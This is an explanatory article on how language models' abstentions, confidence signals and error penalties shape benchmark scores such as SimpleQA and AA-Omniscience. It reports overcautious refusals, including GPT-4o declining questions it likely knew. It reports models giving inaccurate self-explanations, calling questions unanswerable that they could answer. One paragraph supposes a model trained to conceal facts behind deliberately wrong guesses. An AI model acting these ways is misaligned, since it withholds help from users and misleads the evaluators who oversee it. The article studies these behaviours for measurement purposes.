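When C answers only the questions where its confidence is above 0.5, it attempts 50% of them and gets 79% of its attempts right. A model that was 79% sure of every answer and skipped half the questions at random would have the same attempt rate and accuracy when attempting, on average. A reader who had only those two figures couldn't tell the models apart, even though the second model would get 79% right if it answered every question and C would get 54.5%.

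The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model knows more when it has only become more selective about which questions it answers. Moon had 12 versions of small open models answer 500 questions without abstaining, and then withheld answers below a threshold on a recalibrated confidence signal. On average, the attempt rate was 46% at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while accuracy when attempting was 71%, 82% and 89%. The models' original answers were the same at every threshold, but someone who saw only the accuracy when attempting might think the models had improved a great deal.

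### Confidence signals in language models

An image classifier gives a probability for each label, but a language model has no single number for its confidence in a written answer. Researchers have several ways to get one:

- Stated confidence is the percentage that the model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
- P(True) comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is correct. The signal is the probability the model gives to the reply "true".
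- P(IK), short for "I know", comes from asking before any answer whether the model knows it.
- Agreement is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer.

Wei and colleagues tested several models on SimpleQA and found that stated confidence was too high in all of them, though answers with higher stated confidence were right more often. They also asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. These results mainly concern calibration. Measuring answer frequency this way also requires 100 replies for every question.

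More recent studies measure discrimination directly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model on 99 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) used questions about tables of data. Their AUROC figures are very different:

| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | P(True) |
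|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Trivia | 0.956 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet | Trivia | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| Gemini | Tables | 0.812 | 0.507 |

Both signals look excellent on trivia, although DeepSeek's AUROC depends on just nine wrong answers, since it got 90.9% of its 99 questions right. Moving one of those nine from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11. DeepSeek's P(True) discriminated well between right and wrong answers despite being poorly calibrated, averaging only 0.776 when 90.9% of the answers were right.

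On tables, P(True) was close to useless for all three models in the study, with AUROC from 0.51 to 0.61. Gemini's stated confidence was still available and worked fairly well, but asking the model to check its answer failed to recover the same information. The paper goes too far when it explains this by saying that the second question "actively destroys" the signal Gemini had at first. It also cites an older average of 0.627 for GPT-4's stated confidence. The figures of 0.94 and 0.96 on trivia are far higher, but the questions differ too much for the comparison to measure progress.

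Small models' stated confidence may be of little use. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B reported confidence near the maximum on 97.7% of questions but got only 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. A measure of how spread out its word probabilities were reached 0.701, so the model had some information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a count of how many of ten repeated attempts were correct, but that count requires the answer key, so no model could use it to decide whether to answer.

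Hard questions are a problem for every signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Agreement across samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, but it was only 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence did better than agreement on the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better (0.30 versus 0.44). None of these differences is reliable with only 50 questions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model gave a readable confidence for only 3 of 50, and it was almost always around 92%. The paper concludes that no signal it tested is good enough to be the only basis for abstaining.

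A discrimination figure therefore applies only to the combination of model, signal and questions tested. The model's own abstentions could depend on a signal that no tester has measured, so their discrimination may differ from that figure.

Setting a threshold on a signal takes extra data. Raw P(True) isn't a probability, so Moon used questions with known answers to convert it into one. With 100 such questions, one model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, scored −0.042 per question at a penalty of 3, which is worse than answering nothing. It scored 0.023 with 200 questions and 0.036 with 2,540.

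The conversion can also fail on a different dataset. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the models answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and again scored below a model that answers nothing. When it was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the models answered too few questions, which is the safer error. The guarantee for image classifiers has the same weakness, since a threshold that keeps risk at some level on one set of questions may not keep it there on another.

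### Comparing models at equal attempt rates

A model can raise its accuracy when attempting by answering fewer questions, so comparing this accuracy between models with different attempt rates partly compares their thresholds for answering. Comparing the models at the same attempt rate avoids this problem. Each model answers the same share of questions, choosing those it is most confident about, and the model with more correct answers is better.

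On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% of the questions and was right on 44.5% of its attempts. GPT-4o attempted 99% and was right on 38.6%. To match Claude's attempt rate, GPT-4o would have to withhold answers to 34% of the questions. If it withheld them at random, its accuracy when attempting would stay at 38.6%. If it withheld only wrong answers, that accuracy would rise to 58.8%. GPT-4o would match Claude's accuracy if about 27% of the withheld answers were right, compared with its average of 38.6%. To do that, it would need only a moderate ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But the published results don't include a confidence value for each question, so we can't tell which model would be more accurate at a 65% attempt rate. Comparing the models at 99% would require answers to the questions Claude left blank, which a tester can get by telling it to guess.

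Moon compared two ways of choosing which questions to answer at a stated threshold of 0.5. With a prompt that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain", models answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. With a threshold on recalibrated P(True), they answered 46% and got 71% of those right. The prompt's higher accuracy is what one would expect from answering far fewer questions, with no better choice of questions. When Moon used P(True) to pick equally few questions, accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than under the prompt, depending on the stated threshold, though the uncertainty range for each difference included zero.

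Matching can also test whether a model abstains on the right questions. Without the "I abstain" instruction, Moon's models gave up about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by using P(True) to choose the same number of abstentions. This result is fragile because it ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across models, and many answers changed between the prompt that allowed abstaining and the one that didn't. Two ways of correcting for those changes gave averages of 1 and 15 instead of 7.

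Comparing two models at a single matched attempt rate may not settle which is better, because their risk–coverage curves can cross. Suppose model E is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. If E and model C each answer all ten questions, E is more accurate, with 60% to C's 54.5%. If they each answer five, C is more accurate, with 79% to 60%. C stays ahead up to eight questions and falls behind at nine. E gets more answers right overall, but C's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so the choice depends on how many questions the user needs answered.

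## Forcing an answer to measure knowledge

Models are hard to compare at equal attempt rates when one of them leaves a third of the questions blank. A tester can avoid this problem by telling every model to guess when it is unsure. Attempt rates then come close to 100%, and each model's score is its forced-answer accuracy, which corresponds to the right-hand end of its risk–coverage curve. If the instruction works, two models with the same knowledge should get the same score, even if one would normally leave more questions blank.

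Moon tested this fairly directly by giving OLMo 3 7B Instruct extra training on when to answer and when to say "I don't know", using the model's own earlier answers as examples. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, the training reduced the share of questions the model answered from 38% to about 1%. But when the prompt told it never to abstain, its accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points higher than before the training. The training setup favored this result, though, because it included the never-abstain prompt and taught the model to answer whenever that prompt appeared.

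### Epoch AI's guessing game

Epoch AI made forced answers its standard method for SimpleQA Verified on 27 August 2026. It now follows each question with an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Epoch then tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is far more useful than "I don't know", and asks for a single best guess. Epoch developed the wording with Generality Labs. They tested 12 models on all 1,000 questions, using nine candidate instructions and also no added instruction.

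The old scores depended heavily on how often a model attempted an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, so its accuracy could not exceed 18%, even if it answered all the others correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%. Across the models that Epoch tested again, the new instruction cut the average share of questions declined from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired the old scores.

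Epoch reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score that Google uses for this test, because it finds accuracy easier to interpret. This choice mattered a great deal when Haiku was declining most questions, but it matters much less now that the models answer nearly everything, because the two scores are almost equal.

Because Epoch forces models to answer, its score no longer shows whether they would otherwise decline. Someone choosing a model for everyday questions would want to know that Haiku usually declines when it has no special instructions.

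### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA questions, using both an ordinary prompt and an open rubric that had no error penalty and asked for a best guess. GPT-4.1 graded the replies.

| | GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, ordinary prompt | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
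| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy when attempting | 43.5% | 22.1% | 21.1% | 20.3% |

Under ordinary prompts, o4-mini, the older model, was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was 1.6 points more accurate. Both differences were statistically significant (P < 0.01), but the second is small, so the two models probably know about the same number of these answers. o4-mini's lead under ordinary prompts came from guessing.

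OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quoted in the first section, had already reported figures for a similar pair of models. In that paper, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Neither publication explains why the two sets of figures differ, so the reason has to be inferred from how the tests were run.

Greater caution can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. The accuracy of o4-mini was more than 3 points lower in the later test, although it answered nearly everything both times. The newer model did answer fewer questions in the later test, but it had about 6 points fewer right answers and only 5 points fewer wrong ones. If it had only become more cautious, it should have lost mostly wrong answers. Something else probably made both models recall less or made the grading stricter. Kalai and colleagues ran the models through OpenRouter,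 a service that offers many companies' models, using its default settings, whereas the earlier figures came from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. The tests may have differed in the amount of reasoning, the model version or the grader, and any of these could have lowered accuracy.

The mismatch shows why a tester should run both prompts under the same conditions. The newer model's ordinary accuracy was 22% in OpenAI's earlier figures, and its forced-answer accuracy was 21.8% in the later test. Someone comparing those two numbers would conclude that the model's abstentions had hidden no knowledge.

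### What GPT-5-mini's abstentions hid

The later test allows a better estimate. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its share of right answers from 16.0% to 21.8%, a gain of 5.8 points. It had declined 63.2% of the questions. If its answers to the other questions stayed the same, all the new right answers came from the ones it had declined, and it got

5.8/63.2 = 9.2%

of those right. In numbers of questions, it had declined about 2,730 and could have answered roughly 250 of them correctly.

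Most of the abstentions were therefore warranted. Guessing added 55.9 percentage points of wrong answers and 5.8 of right ones, or nearly ten wrong answers for each right one. As a group, the guesses would lower the model's score under any penalty above about a tenth of a point per wrong answer. Some of the 9% may also have been right by luck. By Epoch's count, 22% of the answers in SimpleQA Verified are dates and 19% are numbers, and a model that can estimate roughly when something happened will sometimes guess the right year.

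GPT-5-mini also tended to decline the questions it was more likely to get wrong. It was right on 43.5% of the questions it answered and on about 9% of those it declined, when forced to answer them. If it had declined at random, both figures would have been about 22%. Treating each decision to answer or decline as a two-level confidence signal, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of about 0.73.

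These results also show that accuracy when attempting depends on more than knowledge. GPT-5-mini's fell from 43.5% to 22.1% when the prompt required an answer. Under the ordinary prompt it was about twice o4-mini's, but that doesn't mean GPT-5-mini knew twice as much, because nearly all of the gap disappeared when both models had to answer.

The 9% estimate assumes that the instruction didn't change the answers GPT-5-mini was already giving. If a tenth of its earlier right answers became wrong and no wrong ones became right, it must have answered about 12% of the previously declined questions correctly to reach the same total. If a tenth of its earlier wrong answers became right and nothing else changed, the figure would be about 6%, and the conclusion about the abstentions holds in both cases.

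Telling models to guess seems to do little except make them answer, at least in models that rarely decline. o4-mini, which already answered nearly everything, lost 0.4 points of accuracy when told to guess, despite answering slightly more questions. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which had left about 1% and 4% of questions unanswered, had the same accuracy under both prompts to two decimal places.

### Declined questions in other studies

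Accuracy under ordinary prompts understated other models' knowledge by more. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right and left about 33% unanswered under ordinary prompts. When told to guess, it got 46% right, which implies that it could answer about 27% of the questions it had declined. It went from 12 percentage points behind GPT-5 to 4 points behind.

Some studies measure knowledge directly by going back to the questions a model declined. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) removed the "Unknown" option and re-asked the true-or-false questions that models had declined. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a system in which one model searches for documents and another answers from them or replies "unknown". Under Moon's "I abstain" prompt, with a stated threshold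 of 50%, OLMo 3 7B Instruct declined 483 of 500 questions.

The table lists these results beside the estimates from totals, which are marked "about". The last column shows the error penalty above which declining questions scored better on average than guessing, calculated from the share of declined questions that the model could answer.

| Model and type of question | Right when it chose to answer | Right on declined questions | Penalty above which declining paid |
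|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 43.5% | about 9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with retrieved documents | 53.8% | 10.9% | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SimpleQA | about 55% | about 27% | 0.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, trivia | not given | 32% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA with four options | 69.1% | about 60% | 1.5 |
| Several models, true or false | not given | about 66% (measured) | 1.9 |

The retrieval system's low figure mostly reflects what the documents contained. The system abstained when it judged the evidence insufficient, so the result measures its reading of the documents more than what the model had memorised.

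Ordinary accuracy can be a poor measure of what a model knows. OLMo answered only 17 of 500 questions, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 3.4%. But when forced to answer the questions it had declined, it was right nearly a third of the time.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose one of four options. With a fifth option for abstaining, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. By the same arithmetic as before, it could have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined, so guessing on them would have raised its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

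The prompt probably explains much of this. It told GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o answered only half the time when its confidence was about 77%, so it declined many questions it was more likely than not to get right. It also chose poorly which questions to answer, since it was right nearly as often on those it declined as on those it answered. The probabilities it gave to the options would have been a much better guide, since they separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

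### Luck on multiple-choice questions

The high figures at the bottom of the table also include many lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance g of being right each time. Its forced-answer accuracy is k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives

k = (forced-answer accuracy − g)/(1 − g)

When g is 1 divided by the number of options, this is the exam formula from the first section, applied to a test with no blanks. On the true-or-false questions, g is 50%, so an accuracy of 66% corresponds to knowing 32% of the answers, which is well above zero. The paper concludes that many of the abstentions came from a bias caused by the extra option.

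If GPT-4o guessed blindly among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it would guess correctly 25% of the time, which implies that it knew the answers to about 46% of the questions it had declined. But some wrong options were less plausible than others. One question asked who had received an engineering award in 2010, and one of the options was "Golden Gate". If GPT-4o could always rule out two options and guess between the others, its guesses would be correct 50% of the time, and the estimate of its knowledge would fall to 19%. Ruling out an option also takes some knowledge, so no single correction for guessing is right.

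Open-ended questions largely avoid this problem, so the original SimpleQA is a better test for forced answers than a multiple-choice version. This also makes the contrast between GPT-5-mini's 9% and GPT-4o's 60% less dramatic than it looks.

### Other limits of forced answers

Some models don't produce a usable answer even when told to. Moon gave OLMo 3 7B Instruct 3,000 trivia questions with the instruction never to abstain. It still abstained on 28, and another 432 replies hit the length limit. Moon left out these 460 replies, and the model was right on 53% of the rest. Counting them as wrong would lower its accuracy to about 45%. Testers should therefore report the share of replies that contained no answer alongside a forced-answer score, and they should allow enough length for the model to finish.

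A model may also give a different answer under a different prompt, so its forced answer isn't always the one it withheld when it could abstain. In the GPT-4o experiment, after the abstention option was added, the model still favoured its forced answer over the other three in 82% of cases. Its confidence across the options was more stable on the questions it answered than on those it declined. If GPT-5-mini behaves similarly, that supports the assumption behind the 9% estimate, which is only that the model's answers stay the same on the questions it answered. But it also means one forced answer to a declined question is a noisy sign of what the model knows, and asking several times would be safer.

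Telling a model to guess might make it reason less, because the prompt implies that errors don't matter, or more, because it can no longer stop at "I don't know". The steady scores of o4-mini, Gemini and Grok are weak evidence against a large effect. But a model like GPT-5-mini might still have stopped reasoning early on the questions it declined and reasoned longer once it had to answer them. A tester could check by comparing the length of its reasoning under the two prompts. If it reasoned longer when forced to answer, part of the gain would come from the extra reasoning.

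Researchers with access to a model's internal state can change how often it answers without rewording the prompt. The GPT-4o study did this with Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared the model's internal activity when it was confident with its activity when it was not, then added or subtracted the difference as it processed each question. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with confidence turned down and 7.0% with confidence turned up. Accuracy when attempting fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, which implies that Gemma was right on about half of the extra questions it answered. These questions also had four options, so the extra right answers include lucky guesses, and the method changes the model's confidence as well as its decision to answer.

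None of these methods would expose a model that withholds what it knows. If training had taught a model to conceal certain facts, it could respond to a request for its best guess with a wrong answer, and a grader would conclude that it didn't know the right one. Asking the model why it declined wouldn't help much either, because its explanation may be wrong even if it isn't concealing anything. In the true-or-false study, models explained 94.6% to 100% of their abstentions by saying the question was unanswerable, although they had answered about two-thirds of the same questions correctly when "Unknown" was no longer an option. Forced-answer accuracy is best read as the share of questions a model will answer correctly when asked to try, which can be lower than the share whose answers it has learned.

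## How the choice of score reorders models

Published results usually give the share of questions each model got right, got wrong and left unanswered. Without forced answers or confidence values, a reader can't compare models at equal attempt rates, but can still work out which model scores higher under a given penalty for wrong answers. The ranking often changes with the penalty, and a simple formula gives the penalty at which the ranking of two models switches.

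### The penalty at which two models swap places

Suppose one model gets a share c₁ of the questions right and e₁ wrong, and another gets c₂ right and e₂ wrong. At an error penalty of L they score c₁ − L·e₁ and c₂ − L·e₂. Setting the two scores equal and solving for L gives the swap point:

L* = (c₁ − c₂)/(e₁ − e₂)

The break-even penalty, L*, is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in error rate. For the invented models A and B, it is (40 − 35)/(60 − 15), or 0.11. A leads when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a ninth of the credit for a right one, and B leads at any higher penalty. If the more accurate model also makes fewer errors, L* is negative, so that model leads at every penalty.

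On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty, GPT-4o scores higher only when the penalty is less than 0.38 points, which is its 9.3-point lead in right answers divided by its 24.7-point excess of wrong ones.

Based on the totals, about 27% of GPT-4o's extra answers were right, the same as the confidence threshold at a penalty of 0.38. GPT-4o therefore leads at lower penalties, where answers with a 27% chance of being right raise the expected score, and trails at higher ones.

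Because a different set of 4,326 similar questions would give slightly different rates, the swap point could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.48. The old SAT deduction of 0.25 would probably leave GPT-4o ahead, and a deduction of 0.5 would put Claude ahead. For GPT-5-mini and o4-mini under ordinary prompts, the swap point is only 0.08.

### Eight models from 2024

Wei and colleagues published all three shares for eight models, and Ravikumar rescored them at penalties of 1 and 2. Newer models have since replaced all eight, but the results show how much a ranking can depend on the score. Each cell gives the score per 100 questions, or the percentage, with the rank in parentheses.

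| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when attempting | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 (1) | 47.0 (1) | 44.8 (1) | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 (2) | 38.6 (4) | 38.4 (2) | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 (3) | 44.5 (2) | 35.0 (3) | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 (4) | 38.8 (3) | 29.3 (4) | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
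| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 (5) | 8.7 (8) | 8.6 (7) | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
| o1-mini | 8.1 (6) | 11.3 (7) | 9.4 (5) | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 (7) | 22.9 (5) | 9.2 (6) | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 (8) | 20.6 (6) | 8.2 (8) | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |

GPT-4o falls from second on accuracy to sixth at a penalty of 1. As the penalty rises, it drops behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.38, Claude 3 Opus at 0.62, Claude 3 Sonnet at 0.78 and Claude 3 Haiku at 0.80. Haiku gets only 5.1% of the questions right. GPT-4o gets 33 more right per 100 questions but also 41 more wrong, so it scores lower than Haiku at a penalty of 1.

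The F-score leaves the top four in the same order as accuracy. Two models always rank the same way by F-score as they do at a penalty of F/(2 − F), where F is either model's F-score. The highest F-score here, 44.8%, corresponds to a penalty of 0.29, so the F-score can't reverse any pair whose swap point is above that. An example from Wei and colleagues shows how lightly the F-score penalizes wrong answers. A model that answers everything and gets 30% right has about the same F-score as one that gets 19% right overall and 80% right when it attempts an answer. At a penalty of 1, the first would score −40 and the second about +14.

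Some of the ranks in the table are too close to call. For a model that scores s per question on n questions, the standard error of the score is

√((c + L²e − s²)/n)

The standard error of the gap between two models is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and a gap more than twice that size is unlikely to be due to chance. This test is rough because the models all answered the same questions, which usually makes the real uncertainty smaller. Checking that would require each model's results on each question.

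At a penalty of 1, GPT-4o is 8.1 points behind Claude 3 Haiku, well over the roughly 3.3 needed to separate them, so its fall to sixth is real. o1-preview's 1.8-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too small to separate them. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku are within 1.1 points of each other, which is also too close to rank, and Ravikumar treats them as tied too. At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku are tied, but both are clearly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The F-scores of the bottom four models are too close to rank.

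### When never answering comes first

At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first, though it answered 5.7% of the questions correctly. All eight models scored below zero, which is the score a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question.

This program gives no right or wrong answers, so its swap point with any model is that model's accuracy divided by its error rate. For o1-preview, this is 42.7/48.1, or 0.89, the highest of the eight. If the program were included in the ranking, o1-preview would rank first at penalties below 0.89 and the program would rank first at penalties above it. Among the eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes o1-preview at 1.15, and Claude 3 Sonnet overtakes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.38. Both penalties are above 0.89, so all eight models would score higher there if they declined every question.

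Ranking the silent program first is right if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who relied on o1-preview for 100 SimpleQA questions would then gain about 43 points from right answers and lose about 96 from wrong ones, so they would be better off without the model. No other model in the table would help them either.

The result would be useless as a ranking of knowledge even without the program, which knows nothing. Once scores are below zero, a less accurate model can rank higher by attempting fewer questions. At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet lost an average of 1.3 points per attempt and o1-preview lost 0.6, but Claude 3 Sonnet ranked higher because it attempted 25% of the questions, while o1-preview attempted 91%. At this penalty, the models rank exactly by error rate, from lowest to highest, so right answers affect their scores but not their order.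 The order of the eight models last changes at a penalty of 1.71 and stays the same at any higher penalty.

Ravikumar calls a leaderboard topped by a system that never answers "decision-theoretically right and useless as a capability signal". His main remedy is to publish the ranking at many penalties instead of one, which shows how heavily errors must be penalized before each model stops being worth consulting. Varying the penalty is enough to cover every rule that gives fixed points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, provided that a right answer earns the most and a wrong one no more than an abstention. Each such rule gives the same ranking as some confidence threshold.

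He would also score how well a model's stated confidence matches its results on the questions it answers. A system that answers nothing would have no such score, so a reader could see that its first place was not evidence of good judgement. SimpleQA results don't include that measure.

The prompt didn't mention a penalty for wrong answers, so the table shows what the eight models' ordinary behaviour would have scored. Some of them might have answered fewer questions if the prompt had mentioned a penalty, and rescoring the same answers with more penalties can't show whether they would have.

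### Four models in February 2026

Stating the penalty in the prompt also changes the ranking of the four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested. The scores below are without the consistency check, with ranks again in parentheses. The unanswered share is for ordinary prompts.

| Model | Accuracy | Unanswered | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
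| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 (1) | 1% | 0.43 (1) | 0.46 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 (2=) | 7% | 0.05 (3) | 0.18 (3) |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 (2=) | 4% | 0.02 (4) | 0.22 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 (4) | 33% | 0.07 (2) | 0.14 (4) |

The unanswered share follows from the two scores for ordinary prompts. Claude's error rate is 0.37 − 0.07, or 0.30, which leaves

1 − 0.37 − 0.30 = 0.33

Because the published scores have only two decimal places, the exact share could be between about 31% and 35%.

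These abstentions explain why Claude is last on accuracy but second at a penalty of 1. Its swap point is 0.86 with GPT-5 and 0.71 with Grok, and a penalty of 1 is above both. When the prompt states the scoring rule, Claude's score doubles, but GPT-5's rises by 0.13 and Grok's by 0.20, which puts Claude last again. GPT-5 and Grok answered almost everything under ordinary prompts, so they had more to gain from being told that errors lose points.

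Which ranking to use depends on how people will use the model. Someone who types a question with no other instructions gets the model's default behaviour, and Claude's extra caution then helps if a wrong answer is about as bad as a right answer is good. The last column is the relevant one for a company that can state the penalty for errors in every prompt.

Sampling error can't easily explain the reversal between Claude and Grok. Claude is 0.05 ahead when the rule is unstated and 0.08 behind when it is stated, and in either case a gap of about 0.04 is enough to suggest a real difference. Claude's lead of 0.02 over GPT-5 when the rule is unstated is too small to suggest one, and its deficit of 0.04 when the rule is stated is borderline. Claude's second place under the unstated rule therefore means that it is level with GPT-5 and slightly ahead of Grok. Kalai and colleagues also warn that they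 didn't intend a controlled comparison of the models, since they used default settings and didn't adjust for differences in cost.

All four models score higher than the program that never answers at a penalty of 1, which none of the 2024 models did. Under ordinary prompts, they would fall behind it once the penalty exceeded about 2.5 for Gemini, 1.2 for Claude, 1.1 for GPT-5 and 1.0 for Grok.

Companies don't all emphasise the same score. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 3 announcement as an example of reporting plain accuracy on SimpleQA, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 system card as a source for a "net score" with a penalty of 1. A net score favours models that abstain often, as Opus 4.5 did, although Gemini 3 Pro leads this group on both measures.

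### AA-Omniscience in November 2026

The Omniscience Index also has a penalty of 1, and its leaderboard covers current models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes a revised test, launched in October 2026, with 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. The company removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish models, so most models score lower on the new version. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

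By November 2026, different models led on the index and on accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index score at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

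The attempt rates have to be worked out. For Fable, the error rate is accuracy minus the index, 68 − 46 = 22%, which makes its attempt rate about 90%. For Carbon, the known figures are the index I and the hallucination rate h. The error rate is h × (1 − accuracy), so I = accuracy − h × (1 − accuracy), and

accuracy = (I + h)/(1 + h) = (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11 = 0.59

The top-three lists give only limits for Opus 5.5 and Argon. For example, Opus 5.5 at its "max" setting must have an accuracy of at most 66% and a hallucination rate of at least 14%, because it appears on neither list. Attempts here exclude partially correct answers, which the index treats like blanks.

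| Model and setting | Index | Accuracy | Attempt rate | Accuracy when attempting | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | about 59% | about 63% | about 93% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 54–66% | 60–85% | 78–90% | 6–19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | about 90% | about 76% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 or less | 49% or less | about 50% or less | not known | under 5% |

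Fable gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Their swap point, the penalty at which their scores are equal, is about 9.4/17.4, or 0.54. At the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggested for a later version, Carbon would have dropped from a clear first place to a tie with Fable, with Carbon scoring about 56 and Fable about 57.

At higher penalties, Carbon scores far above Fable. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. Carbon would still score above zero with a penalty of 9, because its accuracy when attempting is above 90%. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none of their models met that standard on SimpleQA. The change since then is large, though the comparison is loose because the questions differ and the AA-Omniscience prompt encourages models to admit when they don't know.

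Sampling error doesn't explain the reversal between Fable and Carbon. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers each of the 3,000 questions once. By the test used above, a gap between two models exceeds sampling error if it is at least about 2.5 points on accuracy, or 3 to 4 points on the index. Fable leads Carbon by about 9 points on accuracy, and Carbon leads Fable by 8 on the index. Carbon's 6-point lead over Opus 5.5 on the index is also large enough, but Opus 5.5's 2-point lead over Fable is not, so those two tie for second place.

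The choice of questions seems to have little effect on the index. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The Claude entries are labeled "Default Fallback". An August leaderboard from Artificial Analysis named Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Claude Fable 5, so a second model may have supplied some of the answers.

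Argon had a lower hallucination rate than Carbon but ranks below it on the index because it got far fewer questions right. Argon could overtake Carbon only if the penalty were about 4 or more. The index and the hallucination rate are easy to confuse, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) wrongly calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

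The hallucination rate can also favour models that know very little. In August 2026, on the original version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, with only a billion parameters. Fable 5 ranked first that month on both the index, with 43, and accuracy, with 65%.

### How the index can move while accuracy stays still

Two of Google's models from the original version show how much a model can raise its index by answering less often. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with an accuracy of 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 13, which implies that it got about 43% of the questions wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a hallucination rate of 50%, which means that it gave wrong answers to half of the remaining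 45% of questions. That is about 22.5% of all the questions, so its index was about 33.

The index therefore rose by about 20 points while accuracy barely changed. The attempt rate fell from about 99% to about 78%, and wrong answers accounted for nearly all of the drop. Giving fewer wrong answers helps anyone who would have been misled by them, but it is not evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro knew more.

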